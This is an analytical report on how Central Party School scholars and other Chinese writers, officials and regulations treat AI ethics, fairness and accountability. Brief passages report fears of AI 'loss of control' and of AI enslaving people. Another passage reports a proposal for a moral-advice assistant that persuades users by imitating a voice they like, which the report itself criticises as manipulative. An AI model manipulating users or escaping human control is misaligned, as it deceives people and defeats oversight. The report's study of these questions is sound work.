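# How Central Party School scholars write about AI ethics

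## The School, its authors and the official language they work with

The Central Party School in Beijing is the Chinese Communist Party's highest training school for officials. Its staff teach and do research, and some write about the ethics of artificial intelligence, including whose interests AI should serve, what would make its use fair, and who should answer for the harm it does. China's leaders, ministries and state newspapers discuss the same questions in much the same words, so a reader has to work out each time whether a sentence is the scholar's own or standard official language.

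The Party opened the School's predecessor in 1933. Mao Zedong headed the School in the 1940s, and Xi Jinping headed it from 2007 to 2012. Cai Qi, who ranks fifth on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's small top leadership group, has been its president since June 2026. In 2018 the Party merged the National Academy of Governance into the School, and the combined institution keeps both names.

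The students are mostly serving officials. The World Economic Forum, in *Party School of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*, says the School's task is to train senior and mid-rank cadres (the Party's word for officials) and Marxist theorists, and calls the School an important think tank. Bureau chiefs generally attend for at least two months, county Party secretaries for at least three weeks, and younger officials for at least four months. Party theory and "Party spirit", which covers loyalty and discipline, take up at least 70 percent of class hours.

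The School answers to the Party's Central Committee. In *习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*, a December 2015 speech to a national conference on Party schools, Xi told the schools to do whatever the central leadership asks of them and said that it is for the Party to judge the quality of their scholarship. The Central Party School heads a system that Xi put at close to 3,000 schools, from the center down to the counties, with nearly 100,000 staff.

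The School's newspaper, *Study Times* (学习时报), was founded in September 1999 for officials and intellectuals, according to the masthead above Hsiung (2016). That article, *传统文化是独特战略资源*, is an excerpt from a book on Xi edited by the American scholar James C. Hsiung. The School also has an academic journal, the *Journal of the Party School of the Central Committee of the C.P.C*, which the database Oriprobe dates to 1997. The National Academy of Governance had its own journal, which Oriprobe lists as the *Journal of China National School of Administration*.

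### Who counts as a School author

Huang Ge (2022) asks in *人工智能道德增强* whether an AI system could help people make better moral decisions. The byline lists Huang as a lecturer in the School's philosophy department.

Zhang Donggang, whose long essay on AI and Chinese scholarship appeared in *Study Times* on May 25, 2026, is the Party secretary of Renmin University and does not work at the School. Neither does Hsiung. *Study Times* prints both School staff and outsiders, so publication there does not show where an author works.

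Staff of local Party schools are also easy to mistake for School authors. *中国式现代化视域下人工智能发展的价值旨归* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) discusses the values behind China's AI development, and its keywords include "people-centered" and "AI for good". Lu Weihong works at Tongji University in Shanghai, and Zhang Tianjing works at the Party school of the Shengli oilfield in Shandong province. Calling Zhang "a Party school scholar" would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean the Central Party School.

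The School helps decide what its local counterparts study. Its 2020 call for research proposals, *关于申报2020年度全国地方党校（行政学院）重点调研课题的通知*, restricted them to a list of topics. A provincial school could submit at most six proposals, and every school that applied had to include at least one on Xi Jinping Thought, the official name for Xi's doctrine. Outside experts reviewed the proposals anonymously, and a member of the School's leadership made the final choice. A paper from a local school may therefore reflect the School's priorities, but it is not the work of the School's scholars.

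Given these cases, this report attributes a view to the School's scholars only if the byline gives the School as the author's employer. An incomplete search for writing on AI with such a byline turned up one paper, Huang's. School authors have very probably published more, and each further text needs the same check. Huang's philosophy paper is good evidence of what one lecturer thought in 2022, but very poor evidence of a position held across the School.

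### How much authority the texts carry

Massimo Introvigne, an Italian sociologist of religions and a sharp critic of the Party, takes Zhang Donggang's essay as a statement of the Party line. He says a long theoretical essay in *Study Times* is "always a signal" that the Party is setting a position to guide officials, academics and policy makers.

*Original Source*, the Washington think tank CSIS's guide to Chinese publications, describes *Study Times* as a place for authoritative analysis of Party directives, and the newspaper has published some very authoritative texts. In June 2020 it gave its whole front page to He Yiting, then the School's deputy head, who argued that Xi's doctrine is the Marxism of the 21st century. China Media Project's *A Birthday Gift for Xi* (2020) counts He among the key political thinkers in Xi's circle. Readers are right to take it as a signal when someone of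 his standing gets that much space for a claim about Xi's place in the history of Marxism.

"Always" is too strong, because the newspaper that put He on its front page also printed an excerpt from an American professor's book, and CSIS lists a think-tank research fellow among the newspaper's contributors. An author's rank matters, but so do the subject and the article's position on the page. Zhang holds a senior Party post at a leading university, so the essay is reasonable evidence of what the Party is content for its officials to read about AI. It cannot show what the School's own scholars think, because Zhang is not one of them.

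Huang's paper looks the least authoritative of the texts compared here. Huang, a lecturer, published it in a journal of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and it opens with a proposal that Huang credits to the philosopher Julian Savulescu and others. It is more naturally read as a contribution to the debate over that proposal than as an instruction to officials. At least among these texts, the more authoritative one looks, the less likely it is to present a School scholar's own thinking about AI.

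Xi's 2015 speech is the best guide to how far School staff may go in expressing their own views. Xi said that ordinary people tend to trust whatever comes from a Party school because they assume it is the orthodox view. But he also said that individual opinions are often exploratory, sometimes only one person's narrow view, and have to be tested in practice. Staff may criticize particular policies, even sharply, in internal research or through Party channels, but they should be careful about doing so in class or in print. Xi repeated a saying that academic inquiry has no forbidden zones while Party school lectures have discipline. He then limited the first half of the saying by ruling out opposition to the Party's basic principles, even in private.

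So an article with a School byline is very unlikely to dissent openly from the Party's line, but the leadership may not have approved its argument or even seen it. In the same speech, Xi complained about people who seize on a remark by someone at a Party school and present it as proof of a split in the Party. It would also be a mistake to treat each article as a message from the leadership.

### "People-centered" and "AI for good"

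Much of the vocabulary in these texts is fixed in advance. The Party calls a set political formula a *tifa* (提法). According to RAND, the American research institute, a *tifa* must trace back to Party leaders or institutions, and Party media repeat it verbatim because leaders hold that rewording it would change the political judgment it expresses. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether an author who uses a *tifa* believes in it deeply or is simply following house style.

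"People-centered" translates two Chinese phrases. *Yi ren wei ben* (以人为本) literally means taking human beings as the root, and *yi renmin wei zhongxin* (以人民为中心) means taking the people as the center. *Ren* means a human being or human beings in general, while *renmin* means the people as a political body, which the Party says it serves. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person clearly has a grievance as a human being, but it is a separate question whether "the people" have one, and the Party claims to speak for them.

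English readers cannot see which phrase an author chose, and Chinese authors switch between the two. *科技向善的中国答案*, a July 2026 commentary in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, quotes Xi's call to put human beings first. A few paragraphs later, the writer argues that technology stays good by holding to *renminxing* (人民性), its commitment to the people. The example is an AI "community worker" in Beijing that answers residents' requests at two in the morning. Few would object to that under either phrase, but the choice would matter more if what suited the neighborhood as a whole harmed one of the residents.

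"AI for good" is a translation of *zhineng xiang shan* (智能向善), literally "intelligence toward goodness". The article *“以人为本”推动“智能向善”治理逻辑的文明叙事* uses this translation in its abstract and renders *yi ren wei ben* as "People-Centered". *Zhineng xiang shan* gives AI a direction but doesn't specify who guides it or how to tell good from bad, so an author who wants to make a substantive argument has to specify both.

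Since July 2026 a longer wording has become common, *xiang shang xiang shan* (向上向善), "upward and toward the good", or "for the positive and for good" in official English. The older *zhineng xiang shan* is still used. *用善治引领“智能向善”* (Li and Zhu 2026), a September dialogue between newspaper commentators, keeps the older wording in its headline and quotes Xi's newer one in the text.

### The leadership statements that authors now quote

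On April 25, 2025 the Politburo, the Party's leading body of 24 officials, held a study session on AI. At these sessions a specialist lectures to the leadership, and then the general secretary speaks. *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a brief from the National University of Singapore, describes a format of 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of discussion and 10 of closing remarks. It adds that Xi has increasingly used the sessions to push through his own policy ideas. The closing remarks are the part that later authors quote.

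Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist from Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture in April 2025, so the official account contains no work by a School scholar. In CSIS's translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), Xi calls for AI in China to develop in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" direction. Much of the speech concerned industry and self-reliance, above all in advanced chips and basic software. To address risks, Xi wanted faster work on laws and ethical standards, and a system for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. An expert committee under the science ministry had already published ethical standards in its 2021 Norms.

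The organization Concordia AI noted in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that this was the Politburo's first session devoted to AI since 2018. It considered the passage on monitoring and emergency response among the most specific on AI safety in any high-level Chinese document up to then. It found the rest of the official account generic, with no mention of generative AI or artificial general intelligence.

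Xi's speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 has since become the main text to quote. Xi was opening the World AI Conference, and Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, reported that it was Xi's first appearance there in person. The official English version, Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), contains four questions that Xi said humanity must answer:

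- How should people get along with machines that think?
- How can security hold when algorithms take part in decisions?
- How can governance keep up when technology raises ethical problems?
- How can everyone benefit from AI when the divide keeps widening?

Xi then made four proposals, called "observations" in the English text. Countries should keep AI development open, including open-source software, and spread its use through industry. They should guard against its risks with laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI under human control at all times. Here Xi also complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations, and "humanity's common values" should shape AI's values. Finally, countries should work through the United Nations toward shared rules and help poorer nations build their capacity.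 The speech also refers to the 2023 Initiative, China's statement of principles for international AI rules.

The proposals do not answer the questions one by one. Xi said little about living with thinking machines beyond calling for AI to be a trusted tool under human control. The proposals answer the ethics question in general terms, referring to law and shared values. The use of fairness has also changed. In April 2025 "equitable" described the direction of China's own AI, whereas in Shanghai Xi spoke mainly of justice between countries and warned against "new historical injustice" toward the Global South. He did not say who should answer to a person harmed by an AI system.

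Specialists outside China paid most attention to the passages on risk. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati wrote that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" (失控) over AI in particular. "Controllable" had long been a standard word in Chinese AI policy, but Arcesati noted that it can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thought "loss of control" probably meant AI systems that misbehave, and doubted that the speech showed worry about alignment (making an AI system's goals match human intentions) as safety researchers abroad understand it. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift, since Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks.

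The wording spread within days. On July 18 Qiushi's *推动人工智能以人为本、向上向善* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal, reprinted the four questions word for word and listed the four proposals. On July 19 Yuan (2026), in *人工智能向何处去？*, for the China News Service, reduced the message to eight characters, 向上向善、造福人类 ("upward, toward the good, for the benefit of humanity"). *People's Daily* opened its July 24 commentary with the same four questions. Xi's list of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response predates the speech, having already appeared in the account of the April 2025 session. Nearly every official writer repeats this language, so when a School author does so after July 2026, only what the author adds can count as the author's own view.

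## People-centered development and "AI for good"

The two slogans rest on an argument with four steps. Jiang Yong (2026), in *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴*, an essay on the ethics of AI governance for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, sets out all of them:

1. AI is a tool that human labor has made.
2. A tool has no ends of its own.
3. People must therefore set its ends and keep the final decision.
4. The measure of success is whether AI serves human development and the public benefit.

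Jiang, a lecturer in Marxism at Nanjing Normal University, and the other writers who support the argument below are all from outside the School. Huang Ge, the only School author here, agrees with the argument's third step but disputes much of the second.

### The tool argument

Jiang bases the first step on Marx, who wrote that nature builds no machines and that locomotives and telegraphs are organs of the human brain made by the human hand. Yang Jianlei (2026), a professor of computer science at Beihang University, makes the same point in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts*. Yang calls AI "objectified labor", meaning past human work that is now fixed in a product. Liu Fangxi (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, goes a little further in *自动社会机械大脑*, arguing that what a computer produces is still society's intelligence, and that people who treat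 it as a non-human force have mistaken a social power for an alien one.

For the second step, Jiang uses another of Marx's phrases, the "inner measure" that people apply to what they make. Jiang reads it as value judgment and moral choice, and says that a machine can imitate human thinking without having either. Yang agrees that predicting from patterns in data gives a machine no consciousness, values or moral responsibility.

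This is the weakest part of the argument, because both authors do little more than assert it. Marx was writing about railways and spinning machines, and a quotation about them can't settle whether a system that makes its own plans is the same kind of thing. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Yang's statement, earlier in the article, that industrial machines have developed from tools that passively carry out orders into "active" collaborating agents that perceive and decide.

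The third step follows from the second only with a further premise. That a machine has no ends of its own does not mean a human must approve everything it does. People set a thermostat's temperature, for example, and then leave it alone. Jiang supplies the missing premise by limiting the demand to decisions that affect basic rights and dignity. In court rulings, medical diagnosis and resource allocation, an algorithm may inform the decision, but a human must make it. For tutoring and public services, Jiang asks only for strict ethical review of the algorithms.

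Wang Liang (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, reaches nearly the same rule in *人工智能何以向上向善*, starting from what machines get wrong. Distance, glare, bad weather or an obstruction may prevent a machine from recognizing a traffic light that any driver can read. An AI system can detect correlations but may not identify their causes, and a doctor has to treat individual patients whose histories and needs differ. Wang therefore argues that AI is suited to assisting people in medicine, transport, education and public safety, but should not make the final decision alone.

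The difference between the two routes matters because Wang's reason gets weaker as machines improve, while Jiang's does not. On Jiang's view, a machine that diagnosed better than any doctor would still have no standing to decide. Tang Shiqi's *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (2026) shows how quickly a reason like Wang's could stop applying. Tang, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, thinks AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds. Tang says it still lacks intuition, morality and feeling, but declines to predict that it always will.

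It is also unclear whether "AI is a tool" is meant as a fact or a wish. In July 2026 *Qiushi* printed a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool of human beings"). That appeal makes sense only if AI could stop being a tool. Jiang, too, warns that AI could slip out of control or become an instrument for oppressing people. The most charitable reading is that AI is a tool today and that people have to work to keep it one, partly by maintaining their own judgment. Jiang asks schools to strengthen critical thinking for this reason. But on that reading the first two steps describe a situation that could change, so they can't guarantee the third.

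### Whose development counts

Jiang measures success by the free and full development of human beings, another phrase from Marx, and puts each person's dignity and rights first. This is the *ren* sense of "people-centered". Lu and Zhang, from Tongji University and the Shengli Oilfield Party school, use the *renmin* sense, in which AI serves the people as a whole. They trace the idea from Marx and Lenin through each Chinese leader from Mao to Xi, and call the result *zhineng huimin* (智能惠民), AI that benefits the people. They define it as using AI to make public services more efficient and daily life more convenient, with the aim of breaking up technological monopolies and closing the digital divide.

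Their paper also helps explain why so many scholars are writing on this subject. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an opinion on spreading AI through the economy. According to Lu and Zhang, the State Council used it to ask scholars in philosophy and the social sciences to work toward a theoretical system for the existing slogan "AI for good".

Lu and Zhang's examples are mostly about convenience. A government service center in Beijing's Fengtai district uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to speed up approvals, and Postal Savings Bank of China has a robot teller that works around the clock. For the teller, they cite the software company's own announcement that it had won a prize, which is poor evidence that customers are better off. The most interesting case is a platform in Hangzhou that collects residents' opinions, because it gives residents at least some say in what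 counts as a benefit, while in the other examples they mainly receive services.

The authors are franker about jobs, saying that AI may displace workers and that biased algorithms can widen the income gap between groups with different skills. They also insist that AI must not become a tool for capital to chase profit. They do not explain how to tell whether a system passes the test if it helps most people but deprives some of their livelihood.

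### Huang Ge's paper on moral enhancement

Huang starts instead with "moral enhancement", the idea of using technology to make people behave better. Philosophers have proposed doing this through biological intervention, gene editing or brain stimulation, but many others object to altering the human body. An AI system that gave moral advice would avoid that objection. But can something be a useful moral guide if it isn't a moral agent, meaning something that can make moral judgments and act on them?

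Huang takes up three doubts. The first is about understanding. The philosopher John Searle held that a program processes symbols without understanding them, and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that computers beat humans only at certain kinds of task. The second is about feeling. If morality depends on sympathy, as David Hume and Adam Smith thought, a machine without emotions seems to lack an essential part of morality. The third comes from the tradition of Immanuel Kant, in which a moral agent freely follows laws it gives itself, and a machine lacks the free will to do so.

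Huang thinks none of these is decisive. On understanding, Huang cites the Go program AlphaGo's victory over human players and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that understanding is built from layers of simpler abilities. On feeling, Huang replies that many philosophers now ground morality in reasons, which depend on the facts, the agent, the situation and the agent's attitude. A machine might weigh those more steadily than a person can. On free will, Huang follows writers who deny that moral agency requires the freedom to do wrong. Kant's standard of self-legislation is in any case so high that ordinary people struggle to meet it.

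These replies mostly lower the standard for agency and do much less to show that machines meet the original one. AlphaGo won a game with fixed rules and an agreed winner, and moral disputes usually have neither. Huang partly concedes this by borrowing the philosopher James Moor's scale, which runs from machines whose actions merely have ethical effects to full ethical agents. Huang says the doubts apply to full agents, but an AI system can be useful at a lower level, where what matters is whether it can judge complicated situations and apply and adjust rules sensibly.

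Huang then compares three kinds of system, and sorts them by where moral authority comes from.

An *ethical decision machine* makes the judgment itself, and people follow its instructions. Huang calls this a first-person standpoint because the machine has to be the source of its own moral law. That would require the kind of autonomy that Huang admits AI lacks. In practice, the machine would rely on the values its designers had programmed, and people who handed over their decisions would lose the capacities it was supposed to improve.

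An *artificial moral advisor* takes the third-person standpoint of an ideal observer, fully informed and impartial, and lets the user choose from a menu of principles. Huang mentions two early examples, MedEthEx for medical ethics and a program called Truth-Teller. According to Huang, the weakness of this standpoint is that an impartial observer can give someone grounds for believing that an action is right without giving them a motive to do it. It is also unclear who is responsible when a user follows the advice. After choosing a principle, the user can do little except accept or reject the answer.

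The third kind, which Huang favors, is the *relational-assistive system*. It draws on Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's proposal for a "Socratic assistant", an AI that helps people to think by questioning them. The theory behind it is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's "second-person standpoint", in which moral demands come from what people can claim of one another as equals. The user and the system talk, each asks the other for reasons, and the decision remains the user's own. The system has four jobs:

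- It points out logical mistakes and inconsistencies.
- It makes the user define terms precisely.
- It supplies relevant facts about the world.
- It patiently encourages a stubborn user to reconsider.

Huang defends this design by arguing that people improve through the effort of reasoning, so a system that reasons for them defeats its purpose. This is a third reason to leave the decision to people, and probably a better one than Jiang's or Wang's, because it does not depend on whether machines have ends and would still hold if they came to outperform people. It applies best to personal moral choices. It is weaker in cases like reading a medical scan, where an accurate result matters more to the patient than the doctor's moral growth.

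The fourth job looks like the least safe part of the proposal. Huang suggests that the assistant could approach the subject from an angle the user finds easy to accept and imitate a voice the user likes. These techniques can persuade people whether or not the advice is good. Huang worries that the designers of the first two systems might manipulate their users, but the assistant's designers would also have to choose which facts to supply and which opinions to call mistaken.

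Huang treats the assistant as more than an instrument, giving the human primary responsibility for a decision and the AI system secondary responsibility. Huang argues in a footnote that punishing a machine makes sense if it operates under public supervision and corrects its behavior after a judgment against it. At the end of the paper, Huang warns that unless rules limit its development, AI might one day gain a standing equal to ours, form its own kind of society and even enslave people.

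Almost all of the theory comes from Western moral philosophy: Kant, Smith, Darwall, John Rawls and the enhancement debate around Julian Savulescu. Huang translated one of Savulescu's co-written articles into Chinese. Huang also cites Chinese philosophers, among them Wu Tongli on Confucian robot ethics. Although Huang teaches at the School, the paper doesn't draw on Marx, Xi or government documents, and neither "people-centered" nor "AI for good" appears in it.

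### A dispute that runs through Chinese universities

Scholars elsewhere in China take both sides of this question. *人工智能体能否成为道德主体？* (2026), an article in a journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, uses Marx to argue almost the opposite of Huang's view. It argues that moral agency grows out of the practical work by which people change the world and themselves, and that AI is outside the social relations in which this work happens. Treating AI as a moral subject would therefore weaken people's own judgment and conceal who really holds power. This last point is a serious objection to Huang's idea of secondary responsibility. If a hospital's software bears part of the blame for a wrong diagnosis, the hospital and the supplier may each bear less, and the patient would gain little from the later improvements to the machine that Huang's footnote describes as possible.

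Other scholars also hold views similar to Huang's. Luo Ao and Li Tao of Beijing Normal University, in *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, describe AI as moving from an instrument toward a "quasi-subject" that shapes how people perceive and act. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue of Southeast University, in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, reject outright the view that AI is a tool. They fear that AI could come to shape human values instead of the other way round, and they want a form of governance that treats humans and AI as two subjects in balance.

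Neither position is distinctive to the School. Supporters of the tool argument work in Nanjing and at several institutions in Beijing, and the journal that published Huang's paper also published Liu's defense of the tool view in 2025. But Huang's paper shows that a School lecturer could publish an argument about AI ethics without drawing on the official vocabulary, at least in a philosophy article in 2022.

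### Who decides what is good

The phrase "people must set its ends" does not specify which people. Jiang writes that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI, and that nobody should impose their own values in the guise of technical standards. The *Qiushi* website's July commentary uses the same formula, which comes from Xi's Shanghai speech. Long Qingzhe repeats it in *数智时代：何以坚守以人为本？* (2026), a commentary for the state news site China.com.cn, and adds that designers should build respect for people into the technology. None of the three says who interprets these values when people disagree about them.

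Articles in *Study Times* give a more definite answer, though none of those below is known to be by a School author. Cai's *South China Morning Post* report, *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’*, describes one by Li Chunyan but does not give Li's employer. Li urged propaganda officials to make better use of systems like ChatGPT to strengthen China's voice abroad. Li also wanted Chinese media to examine AI-generated content more closely, to make up for what the article called its "value defects". Calling content defective implies a standard for judging it, and Cai recalls one from 2019, when Xi told the Politburo that the Party's mainstream values should harness algorithms.

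Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department, was more explicit. In a *Study Times* passage quoted in *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* (Grey, 2025), he called for stronger "value guidance over algorithms" to spread core socialist values (the Party's official list of public virtues), promote "positive energy" and cultivate noble tastes. Grey predicts that credit scores and job searches will reward ideological conformity, but offers no evidence. Zhao's words concern what algorithms spread, and they are worrying even without that prediction because a propaganda official is claiming the authority to decide which tastes an algorithm should encourage.

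The argument also applies to scholarship. *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), a front-page *Study Times* essay by Renmin University's Party secretary, opens with Xi's description of philosophy and the social sciences as instruments for understanding and changing the world. This description raises the question of how freely scholars in these fields, who are supposed to work out what "good" means, can disagree with the people who use their work.

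A defender of Zhao could reply that every society builds its values into its technology and that the Party is merely open about doing so. None of these authors makes that argument, though Jiang comes closest, remarking that the design and use of a tool carry human value choices. That is surely right, and it means that a tool can have no ends of its own and still not be neutral. It would also be a reasonable answer to a critic who wanted AI with no values. But a Beijing resident who dislikes the values in Zhao's list needs a way to challenge them, and neither Jiang's remark nor the wider defense provides one.

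## Fairness, accountability and the 2021 Ethical Norms

The 2021 Norms contain the principles most relevant to a resident who wants to challenge how an AI system has treated them. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, an expert body under the science ministry, published the Norms on September 25, 2021, and they took effect the same day as guidance, not law. The committee interprets them, and Article 24 allows but does not require government departments, companies and universities to write more detailed rules of their own. According to the introductory note in *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English version from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the document contains no means of enforcement or punishments.

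### What the Norms require

Six basic principles apply to all work on AI: human welfare, fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical literacy. The committee then adds 18 requirements for four kinds of activity:

- Management covers making policy and standards, allocating resources and supervising.
- Research and development covers science, technology and new products.
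- Supply covers producing, operating and selling AI products and services.
- Use covers buying, consuming and operating them.

The welfare principle contains *yi ren wei ben*, the phrase that puts human beings first, but its next sentence gives priority to the public interest. Under the fairness principle, in CSET's translation, everyone working on AI should "promote fair sharing of AI benefits by all of society", "fully respect and help vulnerable groups and special groups", and provide alternatives to the AI service where people need them. Under Article 13, which covers bias, developers should strengthen ethical review when they collect data and design algorithms, and "strive" for systems that do not discriminate. The principle on control gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from it, and "to terminate AI system operations at any time".

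On accountability, the Norms state that "humans are the ultimately responsible entities". This fits the argument that AI is a tool, and it stops a company from blaming its software. But the Norms call for clear responsibilities without assigning them among the people who may be involved in a bad decision, such as the programmer, the vendor, the official who bought the system and the clerk who relied on it.

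Little is known about how School scholars read these provisions. An incomplete search found no text on the Norms with a School byline. It included only one search each for He Zhe and Zhang Xiaoyu, two likely authors on public administration and law, so either may well have written about the Norms. Huang Ge's idea of secondary responsibility for AI systems probably conflicts only slightly with the accountability principle, because humans still bear primary responsibility.

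### Two senses of fairness

Chinese documents on AI use "fairness" for two different demands, and a country could do well on one and badly on the other. Fairness as shared benefit concerns who gains from AI, for example whether rural clinics get the diagnostic software that city hospitals have. Fairness as equal treatment concerns how algorithmic decisions affect people, for example whether an algorithm makes more mistakes about one group than another.

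The same committee listed "fairness and justice" and "inclusiveness and sharing" as separate items in its 2019 *新一代人工智能治理原则*, the governance principles that the Norms were meant to refine. In 2021 it moved sharing into the fairness principle, where it takes up much of the space, and left the detailed demand about biased algorithms to Article 13. Someone who read only the six principles would think the Norms were mostly about distribution.

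Scholars outside the School stress different senses of fairness. Lu and Zhang focus on shared benefit in their concern with monopolies and the digital divide. Gu Xin of Zhejiang University and Guo Fenglin of Beijing Foreign Studies University are more concerned with equal treatment. In *算法偏误的公共治理* (2025), they describe algorithms that under-represent particular social groups, misidentify them more often and misapply policies to them. They consider the efforts of government, companies and community groups limited so far, and want the government to coordinate the others instead of relying on administrative orders alone. Without a School text on the subject, we cannot say which sense the School's own scholars prefer.

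### From principles to review committees

The Norms call for ethical review but do not specify who should carry it out. The government's 2023 measures for science in general, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, require organizations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. In August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft of separate measures for AI. The final text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*, is dated March 20, 2026, and the ministry and nine other bodies released it in early April.

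Under the final measures, the leader of an AI project applies to the organization's own committee, or to an outside service center if there is no suitable committee. The application must describe the algorithm, the sources of its data, its intended users and its ethical risks. At least five committee members must attend the review, including specialists in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year.

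According to the industry newspaper 中国电子报, three kinds of system also need a second check by outside experts: systems that merge humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behavior, emotions or health; software that can mobilize public opinion or guide "social consciousness"; and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health.

Most review is therefore self-review, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) identifies as the core of the system built since 2022. The obvious weakness is that a company's committee judges the company's own products. But the measures require organizations to protect their committees' independence, and they bar a service center from both reviewing and rechecking the same project. Committees have had little time to show how they behave in practice. According to Xinhua's *China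 launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the ministry began a trial in May in provinces that already had national pilot zones for AI.

The draft had five review criteria: fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility, and a mixed item on staff qualifications, social value and risk. The final version has six. Human well-being now comes first, privacy is new, and staff qualifications have moved under traceable responsibility. The committee judges fairness by asking whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the developers have tried to prevent bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithms. These questions mainly treat fairness as equal treatment, which makes sense because a committee can examine a dataset but can hardly decide how a country should share the gains from AI.

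The final measures have weaker accountability provisions than the draft. The draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), lists "strengthening accountability" among its ethical principles. It also requires records detailed enough to identify the stage at which a problem arose and the people responsible. Zhu Yue, a law scholar at Tongji University, quoted that requirement in a newspaper essay, *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), as a sign that ethics would apply at every stage of a system's life. The ministries cut both passages. The final text still requires records that make the whole process traceable, so an investigator could use them to find out who was at fault, but the committee no longer has an explicit duty to check that the records allow this.

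Other changes made the measures stricter. For example, the final text adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information to its list of legal grounds for punishing violations.

### The May 2026 Guidelines

On May 19, 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) issued its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) quotes a description of the document as a "principle-based and reference technical document". According to *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the Guidelines create no new rules. They add coverage of service providers and ordinary users as well as developers.

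The nine principles appear in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The first seven match those in the final review measures, in the same order. The two additions are cooperative governance and shared benefits, so the two senses of fairness are separate again. The third principle is against prejudice and discrimination, and the ninth is for sharing and against monopolies. Accountability, one of the six principles in 2021, is not among the nine, although developers are still supposed to keep their systems traceable.

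SESEC also reports that the Guidelines rank the national interest and social order above individual well-being. This ranking disadvantages anyone with a complaint against a government office.

There is no evidence that School scholars shaped either text. Jiang and Shi name Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among the drafters of the Guidelines. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) lists the ten bodies behind the review measures, and the School is not among them either. Individual scholars may have given advice privately, but that is a guess.

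### An invented example: 500 wrong refusals

In an invented example, a city buys an AI system to screen welfare claims. In each of two districts, North and South, 5,000 eligible people apply. The system wrongly refuses 100 people in North (2 percent) and 400 in South (8 percent). Chance could not plausibly produce a gap that large. Perhaps South's records are less complete, and the system treats a missing document as a reason to refuse.

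By the standard of shared benefit, the city could call this a success, because 9,500 of the 10,000 eligible people got their money, possibly faster than before. But people in South were four times as likely to be wrongly refused, which the overall error rate of 5 percent doesn't show. The standard of equal treatment exposes this problem, but it can't be the only standard, because the city could meet it by raising wrongful refusals in North from 100 to 400, which would harm 300 more people and help nobody. The 100 people already refused in North also have as good a claim to the money as anyone in South.

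Under the 2021 Norms, the company that built the system should improve its data, avoid bias, monitor quality, respond to complaints and prepare a plan for compensating losses. If the project posed risks to, for example, human dignity or public order, the company also needed approval from an ethics committee under the 2026 measures. A follow-up review might reveal the gap between the districts if someone compared them. The second check by outside experts probably would not apply unless the benefit affected people's health or safety.

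The welfare office counts as a user under the Norms because it buys and operates the system. It should have assessed the system beforehand and offered alternatives to vulnerable applicants. The Guidelines add that people should keep the power to judge, intervene and correct at key steps. Here, that would mean a caseworker reviewing refusals.

The most sensible reading is that the office must answer to the 500, since it refused their claims, and that the company must answer to the office for a faulty product. This is an inference, because the Norms require only that some human be responsible.

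The right to stop an AI system is of little use to a person who needs a benefit payment. Opting out helps only if a caseworker then examines the claim, and few people would think of opting out before their claim was refused. Under the Norms, the supplier should prepare a compensation plan, but the applicant has no right to any particular sum. The 2026 measures allow appeals within three working days, but only by project leaders who object to the committee's decision. A resident could report a violation through the channels the measures require, which might lead to an investigation but would not in itself get the benefit paid.

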